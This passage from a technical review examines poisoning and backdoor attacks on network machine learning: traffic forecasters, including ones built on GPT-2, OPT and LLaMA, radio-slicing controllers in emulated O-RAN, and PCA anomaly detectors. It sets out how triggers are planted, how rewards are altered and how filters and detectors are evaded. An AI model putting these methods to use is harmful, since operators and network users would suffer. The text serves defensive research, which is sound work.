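### Altered inputs at run time

In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023) test an attack on Milan call forecasts that is run-time manipulation by the definitions used here, although they describe it as data poisoning. They trained a forecaster on clean data and then altered its inputs during the test week. The attacker knew everything about the model. They used altered data in training only as part of the defence.

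The experiment is useful because it varies how much the attacker alters. The model predicts the calls in a cell from three readings, taken one, two and 24 hours earlier. The researchers altered one, two or all three of these readings in 20%, 50% or 100% of the input sequences. The maximum change to a reading varied from 10% to 40% of the data's range. The table shows how much these changes raised the MSE.

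| What the attacker altered | By up to 10% of the range | By up to 40% of the range |
|---|---|---|
| One reading in 20% of sequences | 6% | 34% |
| All three readings in 20% of sequences | 21% | 179% |
| One reading in every sequence | 29% | 171% |
| All three readings in every sequence | 108% | 904% |

The increase in forecast error is almost exactly proportional to the share of sequences altered. Attacking 20% of them does a fifth as much damage as attacking all of them, because a false input at run time makes only its own forecast worse. These figures therefore can't be used to estimate the harm from poisoning.

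The defence that worked best in most tests used a classifier to detect altered sequences and a second network to repair them before the forecast. The classifier wrongly flagged about 39% of clean sequences, which the researchers attribute to the large natural variation in the data. The standard deviation is about 26% of the range, so an alteration of 20% of the range is smaller than one standard deviation.

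Despite the false alarms, the repaired inputs were good enough that the MSE on clean data rose by only 9%. But when the attacker altered one reading in 20% of sequences, the ordinary, undefended forecaster was more accurate than the defended one. Another approach, training only on altered data, nearly tripled the error on clean inputs.

Ilbert and colleagues say their defence is better than Zheng and Li's filter because it retained 92% of the original performance and the filter retained 72%. The comparison is unfair because the 92% is for clean inputs to a model that nobody had attacked, while the 72% is for a model trained on poisoned data.

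### Backdoors that produce a chosen forecast

A backdoor in a forecaster makes it predict a shape the attacker has chosen, such as a steady rise, whenever the trigger appears in recent readings. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this attack for models that forecast many related series together. In the training data, the attacker replaces a short run of readings with the trigger and the readings after it with the chosen shape, so the model learns to predict that shape when it sees the trigger.

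The overlap between examples complicates the attack. If the input covers 12 readings and the trigger is four readings long, nine examples contain the whole trigger, but the chosen shape starts right after the input in only one of them. Other examples contain only part of the trigger, and Lin and colleagues assume that these don't activate the backdoor. They also found that the times a clean model predicts badly were the easiest to attack.

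The standard test uses road-traffic data from 358 sensors in California. Like mobile-network traffic, this data has daily cycles. The attacker chooses 3% of the time steps in 30% of the series and overwrites a run of readings at each one. The share of readings altered is therefore larger than 0.9%, the product of those two percentages. If each run were ten readings long and none overlapped, the share would be 9%.

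Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, repeated this attack on several kinds of forecaster. They measured the distance between the triggered forecast and the attacker's chosen shape, where a smaller distance means a more successful attack. The distance ranged from 3.2 to 22.7 for six conventional forecasters, and from 6.0 to 6.2 for three versions of a forecaster built on the pretrained language models GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B.

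These three models had an error of about 21 on clean inputs. When the trigger was present, their error measured against the attacker's shape was less than a third of that. Neither pretraining on text nor using a larger model gave any protection in this test. The attacker poisoned only the road data, not the text used for pretraining.

Other pretrained forecasters have learned from large collections of time series, and an operator can use them without further training. An attacker who controls only the operator's records then has no training data to poison, but can still falsify the model's inputs, which may be a serious weakness. *TS-Fault* (2026) tested how run-time input faults, rather than poisoning, affected 21 forecasters. Three pretrained models of this kind, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had the largest relative increases in error, even though they were among the most accurate on clean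 data.

Nguyen and colleagues also adapted 13 defences from classification, most of which barely helped. Some defences discard suspicious training examples, but the attack alters only some of the series in each example, and the unaltered series make the change hard to detect. Others look for examples that the model learns unusually quickly, but in forecasting, the training error on poisoned examples became similar to the error on clean ones after a few passes through the data.

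The paper's own defence, TimeGuard, assesses each series separately. A successful backdoor needs poisoned examples that resemble each other, so TimeGuard starts training on examples with less similar neighbours and gradually adds the others. On the road data, this increased the distance from the attacker's shape from 14.2 with no defence to 39.3, while the error on clean inputs rose by only 2.5%. When the series were not assessed separately, the distance was 14.9. Training with TimeGuard took 58% longer.

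A large distance means that the forecast didn't take the shape the attacker chose, but the forecast could be wrong in some other way, and an operator would still act on it.

(The organisers of *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), a competition to recover hidden triggers from spacecraft forecasters, also tried the triggers on a clean model. It did not react to them, while the poisoned model did.)

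### From forecast error to decisions

None of these experiments on mobile or road traffic measured how a network would respond to the bad forecasts. An increase in MSE doesn't show this either, because MSE combines bias and random error. In Zheng and Li's test on Milan internet traffic, the MSE rose from 0.108 to 0.368. That increase could have come from random errors alone, which would leave the forecasts right on average, or from a constant bias of about 1.5 times the clean model's typical (root-mean-square) error. In the earlier capacity example, a bias of half the typical error more than doubled the overloads.

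The clearest measurement of how backdoors affect decisions comes from electricity. *Mind the Intention* compares the attack by Lin and colleagues with a backdoor designed to make the operator's decisions as costly as possible. One of the tasks was to schedule batteries and power purchases in four simulated networks. The average cost was 1.3% above the lowest possible with forecasts from a clean model, 13.3% above with Lin and colleagues' backdoor, and 18.5% above with the backdoor designed to raise costs.

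For the same amount of deviation in the forecast, the second backdoor raised costs by about 32% more than the first, so it was not simply a bigger distortion. In a harder task that also included voltage control and car charging, the difference was 74%.

Part of the extra harm came from timing. Lin and colleagues' attack changes the start of the forecast, while the more harmful attack targets the hours when an error does the most damage. Without this targeting, the extra cost in the scheduling task fell from 18.5% to 15.2%. An operator who checks only the first few steps of each forecast could miss an attack on later hours.

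## Experiments on controllers that allocate radio resources

Unlike a forecaster, a controller outputs the action itself, so experiments on controllers can measure bad decisions directly. In the most direct test of this kind, Lacava and colleagues used software they call MalO-RAN to poison the training of a controller that divides up a base station's capacity, then let the controller run an emulated mobile network.

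### The controller and the attack

The controller is the xApp described earlier, which picks one of 21 ways to divide 50 PRBs among three slices. The slices carry broadband, machine-to-machine and low-latency traffic. Its model is small, with two hidden layers of 64 units each.

The training data came from Colosseum, an emulator in which real radios send signals through hardware that imitates the effects of distance and obstacles. The 35.5 million observations cover 73 hours and seven base stations. Broadband users received 4 Mbit/s each, while users in the other slices received 30 kbit/s or less, so the broadband slice needed the most PRBs. The attacker wanted the controller to give that slice only 3 PRBs, the smallest allocation in the dataset, whenever the trigger appeared.

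In a share of the training observations, the attack overwrites a few KPIs with the trigger and alters the reward so that the 3-PRB allocation looks better than the others. The controller learns to starve the broadband slice when those KPI values appear. It still learns from the clean observations to serve the slice properly the rest of the time.

An earlier version of this controller compressed its inputs with an autoencoder, which Lacava and colleagues removed so that they could see the effect of each altered value. Removing it may have made the controller easier to attack, since backdoors in traffic classifiers needed far more poisoned data when the classifiers used autoencoder features.

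### Fixed and adaptive rewards

Lacava and colleagues compared two existing attacks that alter the reward in different ways. In every poisoned step, TrojDRL gives the controller a fixed bonus for taking the action the attacker wants and a fixed penalty for any other action.

This can fail because a controller also counts later rewards. Suppose a good allocation leads to later rewards worth 9, and the attacker's allocation leads to later rewards worth 2. With a bonus and penalty of 1, the good allocation is worth −1 + 9 = 8 and the attacker's is worth 1 + 2 = 3, so the controller keeps choosing the good one. The bonus and penalty would each have to exceed 3.5 to change its choice, and the amount needed differs from one situation to the next.

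SleeperNets alters rewards adaptively. The attack waits until a run of steps has finished, estimates the later rewards from that run, and subtracts them from the reward for the poisoned step. In the example, the good allocation is then worth −1 + 9 − 9 = −1 and the attacker's is worth 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. Later rewards no longer affect the value of the action, so a small bonus is enough. The attack also adjusts the reward for the previous step so that the poison doesn't change what the controller learns about earlier decisions. Otherwise, the controller might learn to seek out situations in which it expects a bonus, and a test on clean inputs could reveal this.

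Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved that a fixed alteration cannot work in every environment, and that an adaptive one can if training runs for long enough and the trigger never occurs in clean data. They tested both on six tasks outside networking, including video games, simulated driving and share trading. The adaptive attack, SleeperNets, had a success rate of 100% on all six, while the fixed one, TrojDRL, had success rates from 57% to 99.8%.

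### Success at different poisoned fractions

The table gives the attack success rate against the slicing controller. The trigger consisted of unusual values, still within the normal range, for the number of connected users and a phone's spare transmission power.

| Poisoned fraction of observations | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.004 |
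| 25% | 0.01 | 0.004 |

The second trigger, which used impossible negative values, gave almost the same results, with success rates of 0.03, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.02 for SleeperNets. So the attack worked about as well with values that would pass a range check.

TrojDRL almost never worked, with the poisoned controller picking the attacker's allocation less than 1% of the time. A controller choosing at random among the 21 allocations would pick it about 5% of the time, so the poisoned controller still avoided it. Lacava and colleagues attribute the difference between the attacks to TrojDRL's fixed rewards. But SleeperNets also generally altered the rewards by larger amounts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from adapting the alterations and how much from making them larger.

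Doubling the poisoned share from 0.5% to 1% multiplied the success rate by about 30. The paper doesn't explain this jump, but one plausible reason is that learning the backdoor is self-reinforcing. A poisoned step reinforces the attacker's allocation only when the controller happens to choose it, which is rare at first with 21 options. As the controller chooses it more often, more of the poisoned steps reinforce it. If this explanation is right, 0.5% might also have worked with longer training. Lacava and colleagues limited training because they thought extending it would give the attacker an unfair advantage, but a real attacker who controls training could train for longer.

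It is also unclear how many poisoned observations the controller saw. The paper gives the length of training as 150,000 "episodes" in one place and "epochs" in another. The text defines the poisoned fraction as a share of the dataset, but a table defines it as the share of times the attacker tries to poison. The experiment therefore can't show whether the attack's success depends on the fraction of poisoned observations or on their number.

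The collapse at 25% is harder to explain. Lacava and colleagues offer two possible explanations and established neither:

- With so many altered observations, the trigger values no longer fit the rewards that go with them, and the controller learns to treat those KPIs as irrelevant.
- The altered rewards dominate training from the start, so the controller never learns a good policy and chooses the attacker's allocation all the time. The attack software then stops intervening, which leads to fewer attacks and a lower success rate.

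Both explanations have problems. It isn't obvious why more examples of the same link between trigger and reward should make the link look irrelevant, as the first requires. If the second were right, the controller would choose the attacker's allocation whether or not the trigger was present, so the attack's success rate should be close to 1. The measured 0.01 would fit only if the study counted success in some other way, such as by the number of attacks carried out. Running the 25% controller on clean inputs would help to decide between the explanations, because it would allocate PRBs normally under the first and constantly starve the broadband slice under the second.

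Other experiments have also found that attacks succeed less often as the poisoned fraction rises, but at much smaller fractions. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) ran both attacks on seven tasks while keeping the altered rewards within their normal range. In the video game Frogger, raising the poisoned fraction from 0.1% to 0.3% of time steps cut the success rate of SleeperNets from 46% to 0% and that of TrojDRL from 44% to 4%. Both rates also fell in Pacman, although the results there varied widely between training runs. The collapse is therefore probably not limited to radio data.

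This offers an operator little protection, because the attacker chooses the fraction of poisoned data and the attack worked at both 1% and 10%. It matters more for testing, because a safety test that tried only 0.5% and 25% would have made the controller look almost immune.

### The test on an emulated live network

For the live test, Lacava and colleagues installed a poisoned controller on a near-real-time RIC in Colosseum. They had trained it with SleeperNets, using the in-range trigger and a poisoned fraction of 10%. It controlled one base station sending data to one phone in the broadband slice.

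For about the first 21 seconds, the controller gave the slice around 30 PRBs on average. When the trigger appeared in the live KPIs, the allocation dropped to 3 and the phone's throughput fell by 87% on average. The queue of data waiting to be sent shrank by about half, because the sender used TCP, which slows down when the connection gets worse. An operator who watched only for growing queues could have missed the problem.

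The allocation occasionally jumped back up because the trigger didn't work every time. If the slice got 3 PRBs in 91% of decisions and 30 in the rest, it would average 5.4, a cut of 82%. The loss of throughput is therefore roughly what one would expect from the loss of PRBs.

The description of the live test doesn't mention a clean controller receiving the same trigger, so the test alone can't rule out that any controller would have reacted badly to those values. The failed attacks in the table are partial evidence against this, because controllers poisoned with TrojDRL received the same trigger and almost never chose the 3-PRB allocation.

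The 87% measures the harm that one successful backdoor can do to one user. The experiment had only one phone, so nobody else could use the PRBs that the broadband slice lost. In a busy network, customers in other slices might have gained from them. Lacava and colleagues suggest this as a motive, since a poisoned xApp could favour one service provider's subscribers over a competitor's. It remains unknown how large the loss would be with many users, or how long an operator would let it continue.

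The attacker in this experiment is also very powerful. Lacava and colleagues assume that the operator gets the controller from an outside supplier, and that the attacker works on the supplier's side with full access to the model and its training. This attacker can poison 10% of the observations as easily as 1%. The researchers left for later work the case of a weaker attacker who can alter the data but has no access to the model. They considered that case unlikely because O-RAN requires controllers to train offline first.

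As with any backdoor, the attacker must also put the trigger into the live KPIs. They could do this on the connection between the base station and the RIC, or in the database that xApps share. Anyone with that access could also try to manipulate an unpoisoned controller at run time, for instance by reporting that the broadband users need very little, but a backdoor makes the result more predictable.

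Lacava and colleagues expected that the in-range trigger could get past a detector, but they did not run one on the training data or the live inputs to test this. They also did not check the rewards, where the tampering may be easier to spot. SleeperNets changed the rewards by about 15 on average in at least one case, although the basic bonus was set to only 0.1 to 0.5. If each of the three slices can contribute at most 1 to the reward, no genuine reward would be above 3.

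Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge in the SleeperNets paper that the attack's changes to rewards can grow large enough to stand out. Their 2025 paper shows that the attack depends heavily on these large changes. When rewards were kept within their normal range, SleeperNets reached a 100% success rate on only one of the seven tasks and stayed below 2% on three others at the higher of the two poisoned fractions tested.

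The same paper introduces Q-Incept, an attack that works within those limits. It finds time steps where the controller did well and changes the recorded action to the attacker's, so the controller credits that action with the good result. The attack succeeded every time on five of the seven tasks, with between 0.1% and 0.3% of time steps poisoned. On the task closest to networking, defending a simulated computer network against intruders, its success rate was 31% with 0.5% of steps poisoned and 93% with 1%, while SleeperNets stayed below 0.1% at both levels. A range check on rewards would therefore stop some reward poisoning, but not an attacker who can also rewrite the recorded actions.

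### The same attacks on a simpler controller

Attacks with fixed rewards can work on radio data, although TrojDRL failed against the slicing controller. Uddin and colleagues used part of the same Colosseum dataset to train a controller with two actions, maintaining service or degrading it. They poisoned it with TrojDRL, SleeperNets, Q-Incept and BadRL, which poisons only the steps estimated to matter most. TrojDRL had a success rate of 100% in one of their tests.

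But conditions were much easier for the attacker. TrojDRL poisoned every step in about half of the training episodes, and a controller choosing at random between the two actions would pick the harmful one half the time. The paper therefore doesn't show whether TrojDRL works when only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned.

The experiment also does not measure how badly service suffered. The controller's total reward fell from about 0.17 to between −3.8 and −4.7 under the main version of the attacks, but nearly all of that drop comes from a penalty, included in the reward, for choosing the harmful action. At 0.12 a step over 50 steps, with later steps counting slightly less, the penalty alone comes to 4.74. Without it, the total under attack was only −0.16. The result therefore shows that the backdoor changes the controller's choice, but not how much that choice harms users.

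(Uddin and colleagues built these controllers to test a way of removing triggers from live inputs. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, instead search trained controllers for hidden responses, partly in a simulated O-RAN network.)

### Reversing the most valuable experience

Degradation attacks on controllers need no trigger. The simulation of cell sleep control described earlier included one that reverses rewards. Each small base station stores records of its controller's actions and the resulting rewards, which rise with throughput and fall with lost packets and energy use. In the attack, three of the 20 small stations select the records with high rewards, about 5% of the data, and make those rewards negative.

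Zhang and colleagues used this attack as a simple baseline for two attacks that tamper with the model updates. One uses a neural network to generate false values that resemble genuine ones for part of the model. The other trains the model to make the worst choices while keeping it close to the shared model. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two columns.

| Attack by 3 of 20 small stations | Throughput | Energy efficiency | Implied energy use |
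|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed rewards | −10.2% | −3.9% | about −7% |
| Generated model values | −36.5% | −28.7% | about −11% |
| Training for the worst choices | −69.3% | −79.5% | about +50% |

The strongest attack seems to have made the network use 50% more energy while carrying less than a third of the traffic. This would happen if the controller switched cells off when users needed them and left idle cells on.

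Such a small share of records may matter because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, high rewards are rare but carry critical information. Suppose a station has 1,000 records, and only 50 of them show the cell staying awake during a busy period and earning a high reward. Reversing those 50 alters 5% of the records but all of the station's evidence about staying awake when busy. The other 950 mostly describe quiet periods and do little to correct the error, just as the clean points near the centre of the line had little leverage in the earlier example.

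A reversed reward also affects what the controller learns about earlier decisions, so one false record can make a whole sequence of good decisions look bad. In this simulation, a reward one step later counts 80% as much as an immediate one. If the controller's other choices stay the same, changing a reward from +10 to −10 lowers the apparent value of that step by 20, of the step before it by 16, and of the one before that by 12.8.

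Federated learning dilutes the effect. If busy periods are similar everywhere and 15% of the stations reverse their rewards, the average reward for staying awake when busy falls to 70% of its true value. Because it remains positive, it would still favor staying awake for most controllers. This is only a rough guide, because the server averages models, not rewards, but it is more consistent with a 10% loss of throughput than with a collapse.

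The simulation doesn't test this explanation directly, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their attack with one that reverses the same number of rewards at random. We therefore can't tell how much of the damage came from choosing high rewards to reverse.

### Choosing which steps to alter

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *When Critics Disagree*, compared different ways of choosing which training steps to poison. They simulated a controller that sets a transmitter's power and adjusts a reflecting surface, a panel that redirects radio signals around obstacles. The controller learns with two separate estimates of how good each action is. When the estimates differ widely, the action's value is uncertain, and a false reward can have more influence.

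With the paper's settings, the attacker lowers the reward at about one step in eight. A step qualifies if the disagreement is in the top quarter of recent values, and the attacker then lowers the reward half the time. The comparison attack lowered the reward at every second step, four times as often, but reduced the data rate less. The paper shows these results as curves averaged over ten training runs and doesn't state how much the data rate fell.

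The comparison attack was probably weak, however. It took the same amount off every second reward, whatever the controller did. This makes all actions look worse by about the same amount, so it mostly adds noise and leaves their ranking unchanged. An attack tied to particular situations or actions can change the ranking, so it should do more damage even without a clever choice of steps. The better-targeted attack also requires reading the controller's two internal estimates during training, which an attacker who only sends false measurements cannot do.

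Q-Incept's results also suggest that choosing the right steps isn't enough. When Rathbun and colleagues kept its choice of steps and its altered rewards but stopped it from rewriting the recorded actions, its success rate on the network-defence task never exceeded 5%.

*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes another attack on a controller for a reflecting surface. The attack reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the controller is doing well, so that good actions seem harmful. Like the sleep-control attack, it targets the most useful experience, but it assumes the attacker knows the controller's learning method and environment.

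### Poisoning a reward from outside the network

In most of these experiments, the attacker has to get into the training system. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, simulated an attacker who instead jams some of a base station's radio transmissions while its controller is still learning. The jammed transmissions fail and lower the controller's reward, so it learns the wrong policy even though the reward is measured accurately.

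The base station has 11 blocks of radio capacity, and the attacker can jam at most five at a time. The broadband slice uses five blocks, the low-latency slice three and the machine-to-machine slice one. Jamming both smaller slices takes only four blocks, and the attacker learned to target them. Both slices failed to meet their service agreements much more often, while the broadband slice was almost unaffected in the main comparison.

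It is unclear how much of this effect comes from poisoning. Jamming ruins a transmission however well the controller has learned, so even a perfect controller would have broken the agreements. The controller also had little to get wrong, because the three slices need nine blocks in total and 11 are available, so it could have served every slice that had something to send.

The period after the jamming gives better evidence. The controller's reward stayed below that of an unattacked controller, then gradually caught up. Part of the delay occurs because the paper measures service over the last 20 time slots, which at first still include failures from the attack. The rest is consistent with the controller having learned to neglect the jammed slices and needing new experience to correct this.

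This controller recovered because it kept learning during operation. A controller trained offline, as O-RAN requires, can't learn from jammed transmissions until the operator adds them to a training set.

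## Tests of whether poisoned data can be detected

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 1,000 of an operator's 1,000,000 training records, or 0.1%. The operator's detector catches 90% of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It therefore flags 900 poisoned records and 9,990 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged records are poisoned. For that share to reach half, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.09% of the clean records.

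How much this matters depends on what the operator does with the alarms. An engineer who investigates each one will find 11 false alarms for every real one. But an operator who deletes every flagged record loses only 1% of the clean data and cuts the poisoned fraction from 0.1% to 0.01%. Deletion would remove most of the effect of a degradation attack. It gives less protection against a backdoor that needs a fixed number of records, because an attacker who expects the filter can supply ten times as many. Deletion also removes the most unusual clean records, such as those from a full stadium, and a forecaster has few of these to learn from.

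### Small shifts and ordinary drift

An operator could also check whether the dataset as a whole has changed. Suppose the dataset has one million records and the attacker raises 1,000 of them by three standard deviations each. The mean then rises by 0.003 standard deviations. The standard error of the mean (its typical random error) is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of records, or 0.001 standard deviations here, so the shift is three standard errors. If the operator knew the clean mean exactly and nothing else had changed, a shift this large in either direction would happen by chance about once in 370 datasets.

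In a real network, the mean also changes without an attack. If it normally moves by 0.05 standard deviations from one week to the next, this drift is about 17 times as large as the attacker's effect. Collecting more records doesn't help, because it reduces the standard error but not the drift. Successive network measurements also resemble each other. If a million records therefore contain only as much information as 10,000 independent ones, the standard error is 0.01, more than three times the attacker's shift.

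Some statistics, such as the number of extreme records, are more sensitive to the attack than the mean. If the data follow a normal distribution, about 1,350 of a million clean records are more than three standard deviations above the mean, and the attack adds about 500 more, an increase of roughly 14 standard errors. But drift can hide this increase too, since a 3% wider spread in the clean data would add about as many extreme records. The attacker could also alter 2,000 records by 1.5 standard deviations each, which shifts the mean by the same amount but adds only about 130 extreme records.

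Keeping an old, trusted dataset to compare with new data would help detect poisoning, but the comparison gets less useful as the network changes. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) cites an experiment with two datasets recorded at different times on the same industrial test system. The data had changed enough between recordings to make a detector trained on the older dataset useless.

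### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Many attacks in the literature ignore the possibility that an operator will clean the data first. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested what happens when the attacker plans for it. They used five filters, each of which removes the most unusual records before training. The filters remove records that are:

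- far from the centre of their class
- far from the centre of their class along the line that joins the two class centres
- badly predicted by a model trained on all the data, including the poison
- far from the main directions in which the data vary
- far from their fifth-nearest neighbour

None of the existing attacks tested got past these filters, but new attacks developed for the study did, using three false records for every 100 clean ones. These attacks raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

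An attacker can evade the nearest-neighbour filter, which looks for records far from their neighbours, by placing the false records close together. If six false records are identical, each has five neighbours at distance zero and looks normal to the filter, even if the group is far from all the clean data. Koh and colleagues proved that, for some common two-class classifiers, an attacker can concentrate all the poison at two points without weakening the attack.

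Filters based on class centres are harder to fool like this, because a few records barely move the centre of a large class. To get past them, the attacker searches for the most harmful records that the filter will still accept. In one version, the attacker chooses a bad model that still fits the training data fairly well, then looks for false records that would make training produce it. The attacker can also require the bad model to fit the false records well. A filter that removes badly predicted records then fails, because it judges them with a model already trained on the poison.

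The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the operator's training procedure. Koh and colleagues argue that a defence should hold even against such an attacker, but real attackers will often know less, so the results are better read as a worst case than as a forecast. They also considered only automatic filters. A person, or a simple search for repeated records, might find that 3% of a dataset is concentrated at a few points, although repeated values are common in network data because, for example, idle cells all report the same values.

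Later work has not settled whether poisoned data can be detected. In the tests by Suya and colleagues, a filter only slightly reduced the damage on the Enron data. Severi and colleagues isolated poisoned traffic records more successfully, but they did not test a trigger redesigned to avoid their method. Paracha (2026) combined data cleaning with adversarial training, in which the model also learns from deliberately altered examples. Accuracy stayed above 90% against three poisoning attacks, though the guarantee for recall and F1 was only 75%. The value of such a defence depends on whether it still works when the attacker knows about it.

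### Gradual poisoning of a detector that retrains every week

Network researchers have used the idea behind the fourth filter to find unusual traffic since at least 2004. A flow that crosses a backbone network adds to the load on every link along its route, so the loads on different links tend to rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most. On Abilene, a US research backbone, four directions accounted for most of the variation in 54 link measurements. A PCA detector splits each new measurement into a part along these directions and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the remainder is large.

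In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied how an attacker could poison such a detector so that it misses a later denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic. The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything the current detector flagged. During the training week, the attacker adds junk traffic along the route of the planned flood. This extra variation pulls one of the detector's main directions towards that route, so the flood later looks like normal variation.

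The timing of the junk traffic affects how much it raises the variance of the load. Suppose the load on a link alternates between 80 and 120 units, with a mean of 100 and a variance of 400. Adding 10 units all the time raises the mean by 10% but leaves the variance at 400. Adding 20 units at random half of the time raises the mean by the same amount and the variance to 500. Adding 20 units only when the link is already busy also raises the mean by 10%, but it raises the variance to 900. An attacker who can see the current load on one link can do this, and the table's "one link" row uses such a strategy.

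| Attack | Extra traffic on the affected links | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.67% |
| One week, attacker sees one link | 10% | 28% |
| One week, attacker sees all links and future traffic | 10% | 38% |
| Three weeks, slow growth | 5% more each week | 50% |
| Three weeks, fast growth | 15% more each week | over 70% |

Rubinstein and colleagues included the third row to find the limits of the attack, though nobody could have the knowledge it assumes. With 20% extra traffic, an attacker who saw only one link could make the detector little better than guessing. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) report that using more than four directions doesn't solve the problem.

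The percentages in the middle column measure added traffic, not the share of data that is poisoned. An attacker who adds junk whenever a link is busier than average could alter nearly half of all time steps, most of them slightly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this kind of attacker, who can alter many records by a limited amount, from one who can insert a few records with any content. The second description suits attacks on a spam filter better than attacks on a backbone link, where each measurement combines the attacker's traffic with everyone else's.

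### How each retraining moves the boundary

The slow attacks work because the detector compares each week's data with a standard learned from the week before. In a simplified case with a single measurement, a link's load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the detector flags anything more than three standard deviations above the mean. The limit is 130, so a flood that raises the load to 160 sets off an alarm.

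Suppose the attacker increases the standard deviation by 20% each week. This example ignores the rise in the mean and the effect of removing flagged readings. In the first week, the standard deviation is 12, and only about 0.6% of readings exceed the limit of 130. The detector removes those and learns from the rest, which raises the limit to 136. The next week's data vary more, but because the limit is also higher, again only about 0.6% of readings exceed it. After five weeks, the standard deviation is about 25 and the limit is about 175, so the detector no longer flags the flood.

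No week looked much worse than the week before. But if the operator had kept the original limit of 130, about 11% of the fifth week's readings would have exceeded it. Comparing new data with an old reference as well as with the previous week's data can therefore expose gradual poisoning, if ordinary drift over the same period is smaller than the change caused by the poisoning.

This feedback arises whenever the detector selects which records go into its own next training set. The network doesn't also have to store a model's answers as labels, which it did in the traffic-steering example.

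In the experiment, the weekly cleaning removed only about 5% of the junk traffic when the attack grew by 1%, 2% or 5% a week. When the attack grew by 15% a week, the detector rejected more at first, but after about a month it had been trained on enough of the junk that its rejection rate also fell to about 5%.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a companion paper, presents the slow attack as a way to use much less junk traffic. The saving may be smaller than it sounds, because if the 5% weekly increases compound, the links carry about 16% more traffic than normal in the third week. A one-week attack needs about 18% more to make the detector miss half of the floods. The slow attack's main advantage is that traffic rises by at most 5% from one week to the next, instead of 18%.

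The comparison is also imperfect because the one-week tests used recorded Abilene traffic, while the slow ones used simulated traffic that didn't drift. The real traffic changed so much over the six months of recordings that the detector was unreliable from week to week even without an attack. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady traffic is the easy case for the detector, so failing on it is strong evidence against the detector. That seems right, but the experiment didn't test how a slow attack would interact with real drift, which could hide the junk traffic or disrupt the attacker's schedule.

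### A detector that is harder to pull off course

Rubinstein and colleagues' replacement detector, ANTIDOTE, still looks for the main directions of variation, but measures variation by the median absolute deviation. This is the median distance of the readings from their median, multiplied by a constant so that it equals the standard deviation for normally distributed data. If readings have a standard deviation of 10 and 1% of them are made 200 too high, the standard deviation rises to about 22, while the median-based measure rises only to about 10.1. A few extreme readings can therefore do little to turn the detector's main directions towards the attacker's route.

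ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold using medians, and assumes that large remainders are more common than a normal distribution would predict, which matched the recorded traffic better. The paper reports that when the training data was poisoned, ANTIDOTE rejected more of the junk traffic, missed far fewer floods than the original detector, and protected nearly all the routes through the network. Without poisoning, the two detectors performed about equally well.

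As in federated forecasting, medians no longer protect against poisoning once an attacker alters half of the readings. They also can't distinguish a slow attack from real traffic growth if both change most of the readings.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* is a theoretical study of gradual poisoning against a detector that compares each new record with an average of earlier ones. An unrestricted attacker can move that average effectively, but suitable restrictions on the attacker can make the attack arbitrarily difficult.

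Suppose an attacker supplies 5% of the records and places each one three standard deviations beyond the current average, always in the same direction. The other 95% pull the average back towards its clean value. The two effects balance when the average has moved by 0.05 × 3 / 0.95, or about 0.16 standard deviations, and it moves no further however long the attack lasts. This calculation assumes that the detector accepts all the clean records. The result is less reassuring for a backbone link, where the attacker adds traffic to the same measurements that would otherwise pull the average back.

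### Detectors for KPIs in O-RAN

Two recent detectors for O-RAN look for false KPIs in live reports. In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM to recognise false values in reports from an emulated network. It detected larger alterations more easily than smaller ones, and giving it a longer sequence of reports raised its detection rate from 62% to 99%. That improvement is expected, since a run of odd readings is less likely than a single one to be due to chance.

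*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* turns this detector into an xApp. In a test with 50 emulated users, the attacker multiplied the average and the variability of some users' KPIs by 1.2 to 1.5. Using sequences of ten reports, the LSTM caught 98.0% to 99.4% of the false records and wrongly flagged 0.01% to 0.02% of the clean ones. Its detection rate was 98.3% for the smallest alterations and 99.0% for the largest, so size made little difference within this range, but the test did not include smaller alterations.

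These rates would solve most of the false-alarm problem. If one record in 1,000 were false, a detector that caught 98% of false records and wrongly flagged 0.01% of clean ones would be right in about 91% of its alarms. But the test network did not simulate fading signals or radio interference, which make genuine KPIs fluctuate. If those fluctuations led the detector to flag 1% of clean records, only about 9% of its alarms would be right.

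The detector also had an easier task than it would in practice. It learned from examples of the same kind of alteration it later had to find. Its inputs included each user's identifier, so if the attack hit the same users in training and in the live test, the detector could have learned to recognise the victims instead of the false values. The paper warns that such a detector may miss slow, stealthy poisoning if its training data don't cover enough legitimate conditions.

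Both detectors protect a control loop at run time. Neither experiment measured whether they keep false records out of a training set, though they might help. The xApp saves the records it accepts in a shared database and drops the rest, so an operator who trained models on that database would be using the xApp as a filter. An attacker could then search for harmful records that the filter accepts, as in Koh and colleagues' experiments.

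### Removing a trigger from live KPIs

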